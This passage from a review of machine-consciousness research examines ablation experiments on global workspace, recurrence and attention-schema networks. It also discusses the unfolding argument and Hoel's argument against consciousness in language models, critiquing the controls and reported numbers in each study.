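An image network processed each 64 × 64 input image, and its output was divided into four visual modules, one for each quadrant. The digit task was to identify the digit shown, and the two-back task was to identify the digit from two steps earlier. At test time, the digit could appear in a quadrant that had been empty in training, or beside a paler distractor digit. In cue-recall, the network received an instruction (sum, minimum or maximum), then marks in some of the quadrants, then four digits, and had to apply the instruction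 to the digits in the marked quadrants. The test used combinations of marks that had not occurred in training.

| Variant | Digit | Digit, moved | Digit, distractor | Two-back | Two-back, moved | Two-back, distractor | Cue-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Perceiver | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| No self-attention | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
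| No cross-attention | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Removing cross-attention has the clearest effect on the tasks with moved digits, where accuracy at naming a moved digit falls from 0.93 to 0.08, below the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten digits. This happens because an ordinary layer has separate weights for each quadrant, and the weights for quadrants that were empty during training never learned to recognise digits. Attention applies the same weights to every quadrant. But a transformer with pairwise attention and no workspace would also have this advantage, and Juliani and colleagues did not include one.

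The evidence for self-attention is much less reliable. According to the text, the full Perceiver significantly outperformed all three variants on cue-recall, none of which beat chance. But the published table gives the variant without self-attention the same 0.56 as the full model, so either the text or the table must be wrong. If the table is right, self-attention did not improve performance on the one task meant to require all four criteria.

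The results for the two-back task with distractors have a similar problem. The gap between 0.72 and 0.51 is reported in the text as significant, but the larger gap between 0.72 and 0.32, for the variant without cross-attention, is not. Some entries in the table may have been swapped. The number of runs per network is also given as five in the table and seven in the text. The full Perceiver has the lowest mean of the four networks on naming digits beside a distractor.

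Even if every number were settled, these tests would not show that the Perceiver has a workspace. The two manipulations remove selective reading and internal processing. All four variants keep the same limited store, and no comparison adds or removes a path from the store back to the input modules.

### What a workspace has to include

The main objection to the Perceiver is that it lacks competition among modules and broadcast back to them, both of which *From cacophony to hierarchy* treats as necessary under global workspace theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that Baars's original version links the two, because content stays in the workspace only if the modules that receive it send back positive signals.

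The objection is stronger on broadcast than on competition. When a latent vector queries the inputs, its weights add up to 1, as in Goyal and colleagues' soft competition. Anyone who rejects the Perceiver for lack of competition should therefore also doubt the half of their workspaces that use soft competition. The two designs do differ in broadcast. Goyal and colleagues note that the Perceiver's bottleneck repeatedly reads from the input positions but does not maintain representations of separate specialists.

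Juliani and colleagues' version sends content out at every step, and its output includes both the answer and a reconstruction of the image. But the visual modules are slices of what an image network computes from the current picture, and they keep no state between steps that the workspace could change. The Decoder's *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems* reports a more moderate verdict from Butlin and colleagues, who place the Perceiver closer to a global workspace than the language model GPT-3, which lacks most of the theory's features.

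One problem is that experimenters can choose their own criteria. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the related complaint that the designers of older workspace programs, such as the university seminar scheduler CMattie, generally did not say which conditions are necessary and sufficient for consciousness under workspace theory, so it is hard to tell whether the programs met them.

VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, had already proposed a more demanding design, the global latent workspace. It uses at least two independent modules, which may be networks already trained for vision, language or movement. Each module has its own latent space, a compact code for what it processes. The workspace is another latent space that translates between those codes. It may be as large as any one module's code or somewhat larger, but it must be much smaller than all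 of them together so that inputs have to compete.

The translation needs few or no matched examples, such as pictures with captions. It relies on cycle consistency, which means that translating a visual code into the language code and back should return the original visual code. Training reduces the difference between the original and returned codes. The workspace can therefore link modules whose data never occur together, and VanRullen and Kanai give the example of a situation in a video game and a smell.

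Attention decides which modules are connected to the workspace. The current task supplies a query, and a module connects if its key matches. An unusually strong or surprising input has a "master key" that matches any query. The workspace also holds an internal copy of each module's code, which makes broadcast more subtle than in the other designs. When the vision module recognises a tiger, the word "tiger" and a plan to flee immediately form in the workspace's internal copies of the language and movement codes. The system speaks or runs only if the corresponding module is connected.

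VanRullen and Kanai predict that such a system would do better than its modules do separately, especially on unfamiliar inputs. They treat whether it would have experiences as an empirical question, whose answer may depend on the measure of consciousness used. Their paper is a plan and includes no trained network, though other researchers later built agents along these lines. The plan is still useful as a checklist for the networks of 2021 and 2022.

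| Requirement | Goyal and colleagues' workspace | Perceiver in Juliani and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, specialised modules | Separate mechanisms in RIMs and TIMs, positions with shared weights in plain transformers | Four quadrants of one image network's output, and a motor module |
| Store much smaller than the modules together | On some tasks | 512 units in every variant, never varied |
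| Attention selects what enters | Yes | Yes |
| Translation trained by cycle consistency | No, trained on the task | No, trained on the task and on reconstructing the image |
| Internal copy of each module's code | No | No |
| Broadcast to all modules | Yes | To the outputs, with no lasting state in the visual modules to receive it |

The second row matters for Goyal and colleagues' results. In the triangle task, 8 slots serve 256 image patches, which is a real bottleneck. In CATER, 8 slots serve a sequence of only 10 inputs. In MultiMNIST, the four mechanisms at each position have 40 numbers each, or 160 in all, and the workspace has two slots of 160 numbers, so it is twice as large as the mechanisms combined. The workspace is also twice as large on WikiText-103, with 2,048 numbers compared with 1,024 in the mechanisms.

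Those are the two tasks with matched parameter counts, so in the comparisons that best control for network size, the network with the workspace lacks a store of limited size. Hard competition still restricts which mechanisms can write, so some selection remains. But these gains cannot be credited to a narrow store, and a persistent memory is at least as good an explanation.

### Modules that do not specialise

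Goyal and colleagues argue that limited capacity encourages modules to specialise, and offer pictures from MultiMNIST as evidence. They mapped which mechanism was active for each pixel in four generated images. One mechanism was active everywhere when the network had no workspace, but with a workspace, one handled the middle of the digits, another the gaps between digits, and another the areas above and below. The pictures are suggestive, but this division is hard to evaluate because there is no agreed correct way to divide up a digit.

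Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, got around this by inventing tasks whose correct division is known. Bengio is also an author of the workspace paper. In the simplest task, the network receives two numbers and a label $c$ that names a rule, and has to produce

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

One rule might add two numbers, and another might subtract the second from the first. Two other families of tasks suit other kinds of module. In one, the rule determines which other items in a sequence to look up and how to combine them, and in the other it determines how a recurrent state changes. There are as many modules as rules, from 2 to 32, so ideally each module handles one rule.

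Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of network:

- The monolithic network is one large network that receives the numbers and the label.
- In the modular network, each module receives everything and produces an answer and a confidence score, and the final answer is an average weighted by confidence.
- A third network chooses among its modules from the label alone, so the numbers cannot distract it, but it still has to learn which module to use.
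- In the fourth, the experimenters assign one module to each rule in advance.

They trained about 20,000 models, with five model sizes, five random versions of each task and five seeds per version. Every training step used new data, so no network could succeed by memorising examples.

They measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused. For $R$ equally common rules, the worst-case measure is

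$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the share of the work that module $m$ does. It is 0 if all modules do equal shares and 1 if some module does nothing. Poor specialisation means that knowing the rule tells one little about which module is active. One measure of it is

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}$$

where $I(m; r)$ is the mutual information between module and rule, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A value of 0 is perfect.

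A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If four modules share every rule equally, there is no collapse ($C = 0$) but also no specialisation ($S = 1$). If one module takes two rules, two others take one each and the fourth is idle, then collapse is total by the worst-case measure ($C = 1$), but the modules do specialise ($S = 0.25$).

The networks with assigned modules won most of the comparisons and learned faster, so specialisation helps, especially when there are many rules. The ordinary modular networks usually beat the monolithic ones, but often by a small margin, and with only a few rules the monolithic networks did about as well or sometimes better. The modular networks did not find the ideal arrangement, though their design allowed it. Some modules went unused while others handled several rules, and this worsened as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules from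 the label alone helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model, so better training might narrow the gap. They suggest adding a penalty for unequal use of the modules.

These findings weaken the common inference that a network with modules and a workspace performs well because it combines knowledge from specialised modules. The modules may have overlapping roles, and the gain may have another source, such as easier training. A network whose modules overlap in this way lacks specialised modules (GWT-1), even though its architecture contains several modules.

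However, Mittal and colleagues' networks have no workspace. Their modules never communicate, and each network only averages its modules' answers. The results therefore don't show whether a shared store of limited capacity would produce the specialisation that ordinary training does not. A direct test would be to train RIMs with pairwise communication and RIMs with a workspace on the same invented rules, then compare $C$ and $S$.

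VanRullen and Kanai's design avoids the problem by training the modules separately before connecting them. A network trained only on images and another trained only on text are specialised from the start. The system still has to learn which modules to admit to the workspace. VanRullen and Kanai list the training objective for that choice as an open question, with candidates ranging from predicting the system's own states to earning reward.

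## Networks with and without recurrence, and the unfolding argument, 2014 to 2026

Recurrence is easy to add to a network or remove, so it is a convenient indicator for experiments. But a difference in behaviour between networks with and without recurrence is hard to interpret, because a network without loops can in principle reproduce anything a recurrent network does.

According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a visual system without feedback would have only the first sweep of processing, which is unconscious. Part of the evidence is that when a viewer consciously sees a figure, feedback from higher areas raises activity in the primary visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds. This rise does not occur under anaesthesia or when another image masks the figure. Later versions of integrated information theory also rule out consciousness without feedback, because under them a network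 whose signals only run forwards has no integrated information.

Neither integrated information theory nor recurrent processing theory requires a network to behave differently once its recurrence is removed. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts that a feedforward system can reproduce the behaviour of any discrete recurrent system, but concludes that it would do so unconsciously. *From cacophony to hierarchy* separates two readings of recurrent processing theory. If the theory is about algorithms, a deep feedforward network that carries out the same steps as a recurrent one is equivalent to it. If the theory is about physical causes, the two networks differ, because the later parts of the feedforward network do not affect the earlier ones.

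### Recognising hidden digits

Vision researchers had their own reasons to compare networks with and without recurrence. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reviews studies in which the brain responded to partly hidden objects 50 to 100 milliseconds later than to fully visible ones. This delay suggests that feedback helps the brain process hidden objects.

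In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte tested this with six small convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to one local pattern. Three networks were recurrent, with lateral connections within a layer, top-down connections from the higher layer to the lower one, or both. They processed each image for four steps. The other three were feedforward and processed each image once. Because recurrent connections add parameters, Spoerer and colleagues enlarged two of the feedforward networks, giving one more filters and the other larger filters.

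In most tasks, the networks had to recognise computer-generated digits behind fragments of other digits, or several overlapping digits. The table gives error rates on some of these tasks and on handwritten digits.

| Network | Parameters | Digit under heavy debris | Same networks, debris removed | Five overlapping digits | Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
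| Feedforward | 9,898 | 75.63% | 79.37% | 19.57% | 2.99% | 39.04% |
| Feedforward, more filters | 38,218 | 68.49% | 69.88% | 16.50% | 2.42% | 35.15% |
| Feedforward, larger filters | 26,794 | 29.58% | 0.34% | 13.97% | 1.43% | 17.44% |
| Top-down | 19,114 | 17.01% | 3.10% | 15.80% | 0.95% | 8.69% |
| Lateral | 28,330 | 11.13% | 2.11% | 12.31% | 0.95% | 11.51% |
| Lateral and top-down | 37,546 | 9.32% | 0.55% | 11.50% | 0.95% | 8.85% |

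The network with more filters has almost as many parameters as the one with both kinds of feedback, but twice as many units. A fairer comparison is between the lateral network and the feedforward network with larger filters, which have the same number of units and parameter counts within 6% of each other. Under heavy debris, this feedforward network made more than two and a half times as many errors as the lateral one. It made the fewest errors of all the networks when there was no debris, so its difficulty was with the debris rather than with recognising digits.

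Larger filters also beat top-down feedback on four and five overlapping digits. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that a larger filter has some of the same benefit as recurrence, because both let a unit use information from a wider area of the image. Recurrence roughly halved the errors on images with random noise, although they had expected it not to help there because a simple filter can already be optimal.

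The recurrent networks had four steps of computation and the feedforward ones had a single pass, so the extra computation could still explain the advantage despite these controls. Spoerer and colleagues also trained each network only once, so their significance tests cover variation between images but not between random seeds. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

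### Matching parameters, then computation

Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, repeated the comparison with photographs from two large collections, ImageNet and ecoset. The recurrent network had only lateral recurrence. This time one of the controls was a deeper feedforward network with the same number of parameters.

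| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 11.0 million | 58.42% | 64.25% |
| Feedforward, larger filters | 39.8 million | 56.46% | 62.81% |
| Feedforward, more filters | 40.0 million | 60.34% | 66.54% |
| Feedforward, deeper | 28.9 million | 62.68% | 68.36% |
| Recurrent | 28.9 million | 64.37% | 69.98% |

The recurrent network's lead over the deeper one is only about 1.6 points, and it disappears when both use the same amount of computation. Spoerer and colleagues let the recurrent network stop once its confidence in an answer passed a threshold, and chose thresholds at which its average computation matched that of each feedforward network. The remaining differences were below 0.4 points and not significant, except that the basic feedforward network led by 0.7 points on ImageNet.

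At this scale, recurrence allows a network to do more computation with the same parameters and to use more of it on difficult images, but it does not make a given amount of computation more effective. The number of steps the recurrent network needed for an image also predicted people's reaction times better than several feedforward networks did.

Recurrent networks have also matched recordings of brain activity better than feedforward ones. Kietzmann and colleagues (2019) found this for the changing activity of the human visual system. *Beyond core object recognition* reports a similar result for partly hidden objects. A conventional feedforward network fell short of human accuracy and failed to explain magnetic recordings from people's brains, while a recurrent network succeeded at both. These findings concern how well a network models the brain, and a better model of the brain does not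 necessarily perform a task better.

The case for recurrence in models of human behaviour weakened in 2025. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) compared fifteen networks with 218 people who sorted briefly flashed pictures into eight categories. They made the pictures harder to recognise in sixteen ways that earlier research had linked to recurrence, such as covering 80% of an object or scrambling parts of the image. Their controls included deeper feedforward networks with roughly as many parameters as particular recurrent ones.

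Accuracy rose with network size, and architecture type seemed to make no difference, even on the hardest pictures. Larger networks also matched people more closely in which manipulations were difficult for them. Larger recurrent networks, though, were worse than smaller ones at reproducing which categories people confused. Maniquet and colleagues conclude that adding recurrence brought networks no closer to human performance than adding layers did.

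They fine-tuned every network twenty times with different seeds, but each set of twenty runs started from a single pretrained network, so the runs don't show how much the results depend on chance during pretraining, the longer first phase of training. One family of networks also received smaller images than the others, which makes comparisons of size across families less reliable. Even so, the result fits the finding from 2020 that a feedforward network can do as well as a recurrent one given enough computation.

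### Unfolding a network by hand

For a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, the equivalence is exact and easy to construct. Take two units that feed each other and both start at 0. At each step they receive the input $x$ and update by

$$a_t = x + \tfrac{1}{2}\, b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = a_{t-1}$$

After three steps the network outputs $a_3 + b_3$. If the input is 4, the two units hold 4 and 0 after the first step, 4 and 4 after the second, and 6 and 4 after the third, so the output is 10.

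A second network has three layers, each with its own $a$ unit and $b$ unit. The connections from each layer to the next have the same weights, ½ and 1, and every layer receives the input $x$. The layers hold 4 and 0, then 4 and 4, then 6 and 4, and the output is again 10. The two networks' outputs also match for every other input, because both networks do the same arithmetic on the same numbers.

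The original has two units that influence each other. The copy has six units, and nothing in its third layer can affect its first layer. According to integrated information theory, the original may have some consciousness but the copy has none.

### The argument of Doerig and colleagues

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turned this equivalence against every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. They rely on a more general result than copying weights. Feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes, so each kind can stand in for the other. Their argument has four premises:

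- **P1.** Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they base on people's reports of their experiences.
- **P2.** For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
- **P3.** If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their internal workings.
- **P4.** Scientists cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what they are trying to discover.

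Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory are false if the unfolded network can be conscious. If it cannot, no experiment could check their claim, because the unfolded network passes every test that the original passes.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same signals as the areas it replaced, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. Anyone who claims that the patient's hearing is now unconscious contradicts all the patient's reports.

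The unfolding argument also works in reverse. An engineer can insert a recurrent device with arbitrarily high integrated information into a feedforward network, then add layers that undo the device's effect on the signal. The network behaves as before, but according to integrated information theory, it now has a high degree of consciousness.

Doerig and colleagues argue that theories about functions escape the unfolding argument because unfolding preserves the function. They sketch a feedforward global workspace in which each layer copies its content to the next, and other modules can read that content at any layer. This seems to conflict with Butlin and colleagues' claim that broadcast entails recurrence. The two are compatible if later copies of a module count as the same module at a later time, as they would on the algorithmic reading.

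The unfolding argument limits what behaviour can show in experiments on network variants. If a recurrent network recognises hidden objects better than its feedforward control, recurrence may be efficient or easy to learn, but some other feedforward network would do equally well. Researchers can still examine the networks' internal workings. Lesioning unit $b$ in the recurrent pair removes it at all three steps, while lesioning one of its copies in the unfolded network removes it at only one. This shows how each network computes its answer, but under P4 it is not yet evidence about consciousness.

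### Where the equivalence runs out

The three-layer copy works for exactly three steps. If the recurrent pair runs for a fourth step, its output rises to 12, and the copy needs another layer to match it. This method can produce a copy for any fixed number of steps, but no single copy it produces can match a run of unlimited length.

Size is a more practical limit on unfolding. When Spoerer and colleagues unfolded their 2020 network, giving every step separate weights, its parameter count rose from 28.9 million to 212.7 million. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons. They think brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull, and that integrated information may be a useful marker of consciousness in people for the same reason, which would not make it the same thing as consciousness.

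Learning creates a deeper difficulty, because a fixed copy does not follow changes in the recurrent network's weights. Suppose the weight of ½ in the recurrent pair grows to 1 after its first answer. The next time the input is 4, the pair outputs 12, but the fixed copy still outputs 10. In 2025, O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, who also co-wrote the original argument, argued that a static feedforward network cannot replace a recurrent network whose connections keep changing. Many of their proofs assume limited resources, however, so they do not rule out an infinitely large static system that contains a response to every possible history.

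### Replies from integrated information theorists

The theory's defenders had accepted the equivalence before 2019, and most of their replies attack the other premises. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, summarises a reply that would make consciousness an exception to the claim that the two systems are indistinguishable. According to this reply, it is fair to use what we know about a person's internal structure when comparing that person with a black box.

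Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, but nobody can do this for the substituted system, so its reports do not have the same standing. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that this kind of appeal to first-person experience undermines the theory's foundations. If consciousness has no effect on anything measurable, it has no effect on what people report about it, and the theory's axioms depend on such reports.

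The dispute is about whose reports count as evidence. If any system's reports count, an unfolded brain that described its experiences would be evidence against the theory. If only human reports count, scientists can test the theory on people and then extend it to other systems. This position is coherent, but it makes experiments on artificial networks much less useful to the theory, because no network's answers could confirm or refute it.

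### The case for toy models

Albantakis nevertheless defends the study of very small systems. Her toy models usually have three to six units that are either on or off. Calculating integrated information exactly is feasible only for networks of about this size, because the number of states and possible divisions grows exponentially. She uses these models to show what a theory implies, including implications its supporters might prefer to avoid.

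For example, two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace seem to satisfy the functional conditions of global workspace theory, yet the theory's supporters generally do not consider such a system conscious. They could require a minimum size, but Albantakis regards this as unscientific unless the new condition explains something. Or they could accept that the system is minimally conscious, as she thinks any complete theory must do for its simplest case. The theory also has no rule for deciding whether a small workspace inside a larger one is separately conscious.

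Small models can also lead to predictions about people. Integrated information theory implies that silent neurons may contribute to an experience as long as they remain connected, and researchers are testing this. Another small model represents a standard computer simulating an integrated network. According to the theory, the computer's causal structure does not resemble the network's. On this view, adding loops to a network that runs on ordinary chips would make little difference to whether anything is conscious.

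Albantakis helped develop integrated information theory, which does best in her comparison partly because its mathematics is the most exact. Precision makes a theory easier to examine but is not evidence that the theory is true.

### Hoel's argument about language models

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel extends the unfolding argument to language models. He starts from a dilemma that he and Johannes Kleiner set out in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Scientists test a theory by comparing its predictions, which are based on a system's internal workings, with inferences from the system's reports and behaviour. If the predictions and inferences are independent, the system can be replaced with one that behaves identically but works differently inside. The predictions then change while the inferences stay the same, so the theory fails. If the predictions depend strictly on behaviour, they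 can never disagree with the inferences, so the theory is unfalsifiable, and Hoel calls it trivial.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies the dilemma in three steps:

1. A network with one very wide hidden layer can approximate a language model's input-output function, and a lookup table can reproduce that network's. A lookup table simply lists an output for every possible input.
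2. A theory that called the lookup table conscious could only be relying on its inputs and outputs, which would make the theory trivial.
3. A theory that called the language model conscious but not the table would have to rely on some property that the replacement removes. The behaviour stays the same, so the replacement falsifies the theory.

Hoel concludes that no informative, testable theory could attribute consciousness to a language model with fixed weights, and that such models are therefore not conscious. He thinks people escape the dilemma because they learn continually. A static table could imitate a learner only if it received the learner's whole history with each new input, so its inputs would differ from the learner's. Language models work this way in conversation, where the program feeds them all the earlier text at every turn. A theory based on learning is not trivial either,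 because a brain can change without any immediate change in behaviour.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and inputs of only ten words, the table would need about $10^{47}$ rows. Hoel needs it only to be possible in principle, as Doerig and colleagues do with their unfolded brain, and someone who rejects their argument might reject his on the same grounds. But the appeal to first-person experience is less help here, because the main reason to suspect a language model of consciousness is its impressive output, and the table's output is equally impressive.

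The last step is the weakest. Hoel assumes that a scientifically informative theory of consciousness exists and treats any system that such a theory could not cover as unconscious, but a system might have experiences even if no behavioural test could show that it does. He acknowledges that his claims may be too strong, that computer simulations of learning systems remain a possible counterexample, and that the argument does not cover language models during training.

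### Recurrence in language models

An ordinary transformer sends each word's representation once through a stack of different layers, while a looped transformer applies the same layers several times. Two looped transformers, Huginn (Geiping and colleagues) and Ouro (Zhu and colleagues), appeared in 2025. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared them with an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B.

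| | Huginn | Ouro | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 2.6 billion | 27 billion |
| Distinct layers | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| Layers applied in one pass | 68, with 16 repetitions | 192 | 64 |
| What training corrects | The final output | The output of every loop | The final output |

Huginn has two opening layers, a core of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers. The core receives the input again at every repetition. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repetitions during training, so a user can choose how many to run. Training adjusts the weights by tracing errors backwards through the computation, in Huginn's case through only eight repetitions on average. This saves memory, but earlier repetitions get no direct correction.

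Ouro runs its entire stack of 48 layers four times. Zhu and colleagues trained it to predict the next word at the end of every loop, which pushes it to form a usable answer early and then refine it. Wang and Reid measured how far the prediction at the end of each loop was from the final one. The difference was 1.7 nats (a unit of information) after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third.

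A fair test of Ouro again needs two ordinary transformers as controls. One with equal parameters would have 48 layers, and one with equal computation would have 192 layers and roughly 10 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro performs about as well as ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. This resembles the 2020 result, in which a recurrent network outperformed a network with equal parameters and roughly tied with one that did equal computation. But the larger models were trained on different data from Ouro, so they are not matched controls.

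Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn improves on reasoning tests as it runs for longer, up to the amount of computation that an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters would need. This is a comparison of computation, and does not mean that Huginn performs like a model of that size. Wang and Reid consider Huginn with 16 repetitions closely matched to Qwen3.6-27B in depth and computation, but Qwen has nearly eight times as many parameters. An advantage at Huginn's size also might not persist in larger networks, since some recurrent designs lose theirs as they grow.

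Wang and Reid analysed the two looped models by treating each repetition of a layer as a separate layer in one deep feedforward stack, as in the three-step example. They found workspace-like structure in the repeated part of both models. Ouro always runs four loops, so a stack of 192 layers with repeated weights would produce the same text. Ouro has algorithmic recurrence, but someone who requires physical feedback would have to examine the chips it runs on.

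## Networks with and without a self-model, 2021 to 2026

Attention schema theory requires a system to have a model of its own attention. Recurrence alone does not provide one, because a network can use its earlier states without containing any description of them. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) argues that such a model improves the brain's control of its attention. Part of the evidence is that when a stimulus attracts people's attention without their being aware of it, they struggle to keep their attention on it or to suppress it. Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because experimenters can remove the model.

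### Steering a window of attention

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, built an agent that plays a simple game of catch. The ball, a single black pixel, falls through a grid of 10 × 10 pixels in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down. The agent moves a paddle along the bottom row to meet it. Above that row, each pixel outside a 3 × 3 window has a 50% chance of turning black at each step, which makes the ball very hard to see outside the window. This window is the agent's attention. It starts on the ball, and the agent has to move it one pixel at a time to keep the ball inside.

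The attention schema is a second grid of the same size, grey except for a black square that marks the window's position. It contains no information about the ball. Wilterson and Graziano gave the agent this grid as an input, so the agent has to learn how to use it but not how to produce it.

The agent gains half a point for each step when the ball is in the window and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss. Wilterson and Graziano trained the agent on 150,000 games and repeated the training five times from different random weights. They removed the schema by blanking the second grid, which left the number of inputs and parameters unchanged.

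With the schema, the tracking score rose to about 3.5 out of 5, meaning the ball was in the window on 85% of steps. An agent trained without the schema reached about 0.4, or 54% of steps. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked a trained agent's schema, both tracking and catching became much worse. In this case, lesioning the schema and training without it lead to the same conclusion.

One objection is that the agent without a schema lacks the information it needs. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the window's position is implicit in the picture, as a clear patch surrounded by noise. That is true, but a single picture is often not enough to locate the window. Nine noisy pixels can form 512 patterns, and 10 of those have at most one black pixel, so a patch of pure noise looks as clear as the window about 2% of the time. With 64 possible positions for the window, an average picture contains at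 least one false window. The agent could use its memory of earlier pictures to rule out most of these, but it has to learn how.

The schema therefore gives the agent, in a simple form, information it would otherwise have to work out. Wilterson and Graziano accept that longer training or a larger network might have closed the gap. The agent's memory holds only pictures, so another useful control would be an agent with a record of its own moves, from which it could calculate the window's position.

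According to the theory, the schema both helps control attention and supplies the information on which people base their claims to be aware of something. The ball game tests only the first of these roles. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) makes the related point that explaining why a model of attention would improve control does not explain why its content should produce judgements of awareness. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" when they ask whether their agent is conscious. The agent has a simple version of the information that, in their view, leads people to believe they have subjective experience, but it cannot report anything.

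### A schema that the agent learns

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop a schema without having one built in, and when it would need one. They kept the game and the second grid, but let the agent control the black square. The square starts at the window's position, and at each step the agent can move the window and the square independently, each either straight down or diagonally down. The researchers also changed the learning algorithm and removed the agent's memory of earlier pictures.

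The table gives the results at 50% noise. The percentages are calculated from the mean scores, which have a maximum of 4 for tracking and 2 for catching.

| Agent | Tracking score | Steps with ball in window | Catching score | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a movable square | 3.74 | 97% | 1.73 | 93% |
| Same agent, square moves at random | 0.93 | 62% | −0.03 | 49% |
| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | 40% | −0.89 | 28% |
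| Trained without a square | −0.39 | 45% | −0.84 | 29% |
| Trained with a hard-wired schema | 3.73 | 97% | 1.77 | 94% |

A paddle three pixels wide would catch about 30% of balls by chance, and the agents without a square did no better. Piefke and colleagues consider moving the square randomly a better control than removing it, because the agent had never trained with an empty grid. Removing the square reduced performance more, but a randomly moving square still provides some useful information because it starts in the right place.

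To find out what the square represented, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to locate the window. It was right 61% of the time from the learned square alone, 60% from the picture alone, and 81% from both together. From a randomly moving square, it was right 40% of the time. The learned square added information to the picture without copying the window's movements. The hard-wired agent's square did copy them exactly, but this brought no clear advantage.

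Piefke and colleagues define an attention schema broadly, as anything that contains information about the state of attention. The ball was in the window on 97% of steps, so a square that followed the ball would also show roughly where the window was. The square is also the only place where the agent can store information between steps, so an ordinary memory of the same size might have been just as useful. Piefke and colleagues suggest testing whether explicit memory, recurrence or a larger network reduces the need for a schema.

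Piefke and colleagues also trained agents at other noise levels. With no noise, the ball is visible everywhere. At 100% noise, the grid is black except for the window, which is easy to find. These two agents finished training in 379 and 222 rounds, while the agents at 25%, 50% and 75% noise needed between 5,090 and 11,486. Randomising the square's moves did the most harm at 50% noise and much less at 0% and 100%. A schema seems to help when the agent needs its attention and cannot easily see where that attention is. They trained only one agent per noise level, however, so luck in training may account for some of the differences.

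The benefit of a self-model also depends on difficulty when robots model their bodies instead of their attention. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of using 1,000 recorded states of a simulated robot. One learner used the data to learn a task directly. The other learned how the body responds to commands, then practised the task on that body model. Across six robots, the advantage of the body model rose with the number of independent ways the robot could move ($R^2$ = 0.90). Both learners had the same amount of data, but the second used more computation because it could keep practising on the body model without new data.

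### Groups of agents

Attention schema theory also holds that people model the attention of others with the same mechanism they use to model their own. If so, an attention schema should help agents cooperate. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five ways of connecting attention to a control module, a small recurrent network.

| Wiring | How information reaches the part that chooses actions |
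|---|---|
| 1 | Through attention, with no control module |
| 2 | Through the control module, then attention |
| 3 | Through attention, then the control module |
| 4 | Through both, side by side |
| 5, the attention schema | Through attention, while the control module predicts attention's output and switches individual attention scores on or off |

In one game, agents move around and try to keep randomly moving ghosts out of sight. Each agent loses a point for every ghost in the team's view and another for every step. In the other game, two agents clean a maze of 13 × 13 squares as quickly as they can. With ten random seeds, the fifth wiring did best in the ghost game, and it also did best in the maze. Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

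Wirings 2, 3 and 4 are better controls than wiring 1 because they include the control module, though they lack the switches. Liu and colleagues also varied wiring 5. One version kept the prediction but had no switches, another applied the switches to attention's output, and a third applied them to the agent's actions. The standard version did best, along with one that passed the prediction itself to the part that chooses actions. So the benefit doesn't seem to come just from adding a prediction task. But Liu and colleagues did not check whether the module represents other agents' attention, so each agent may simply have controlled its own attention better.

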